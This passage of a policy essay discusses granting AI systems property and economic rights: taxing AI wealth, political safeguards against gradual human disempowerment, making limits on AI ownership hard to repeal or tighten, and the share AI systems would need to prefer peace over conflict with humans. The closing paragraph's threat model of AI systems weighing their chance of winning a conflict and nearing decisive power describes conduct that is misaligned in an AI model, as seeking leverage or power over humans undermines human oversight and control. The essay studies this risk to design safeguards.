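Once AI systems were rich, many people would depend on their money. In the tax package, AI systems would pay about 1.75% of the economy's total wealth each year. If that wealth were five times annual income, the tax would raise almost 9% of income, about as much as the US federal individual income tax. A government that relied on this money would hesitate to drive AI systems away, but it might also hesitate to enforce limits that reduced its revenue.

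A political ban would stop AI systems from defending their interests with their own money, but their suppliers, landlords and human employees could still lobby for looser limits, and would have honest reasons of their own to do so. Some groups already support AI rights for other reasons. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, names the Sentience Institute, the AI Rights Institute and the United Foundation for AI Rights among the organizations that have promoted similar ideas for years.

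Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that AI-run companies could control much of the economy and gradually disempower humans. They reply that the safeguards must be political, since humans will still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They also point out, correctly, that the profits from automation will go somewhere whatever form AI businesses take. But elections protect people only while voters are willing to vote against a source of their own income. This safeguard is strongest before AI systems are rich, so a legislature should set the limits then.

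Requiring a second body's consent could make the limits harder to repeal. Suppose a legislature meets 25 times in 50 years and each time has a 5% chance of abolishing a limit. The limit has a 28% chance of surviving all 50 years. If abolition also required the consent of a second body that independently had a 5% chance of agreeing each time, that chance would rise to 94%. In practice, the same lobbyists and economic pressures would influence both bodies, so the real protection would be weaker.

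AI systems would need similar protection against humans who wanted to tighten the limits. The value of trade may not be enough to restrain officials, as one of Salib and Goldstein's own historical examples shows. The Portuguese Inquisition targeted Jewish merchants, took all the property of those it convicted, and used it to find more victims. Trade suffered, and foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones. The king and nobles could do little to stop the Inquisition.

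The Inquisition kept what it seized, so it gained from seizures even as the whole country lost trade. An AI regulator funded by its own fines would have the same incentive. Fines should therefore go to the general treasury or directly to the public, and an independent court should review them. A legislature could also require the same broad majority to tighten a limit as to loosen it, while keeping a power of temporary suspension for emergencies.

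Even well-protected limits would need to change as AI systems became more capable. If the systems' chance of winning a conflict before they owned anything rose from 10% to 30%, the share they needed to prefer peace would also rise from 10% to 30%, even if they were barred from owning dangerous assets. Holding their share at 11.7% would then no longer keep the peace, but letting it rise would bring them closer to decisive power. Humans could avoid this choice only by strengthening their defenses as fast as AI improved, or by slowing the improvement.
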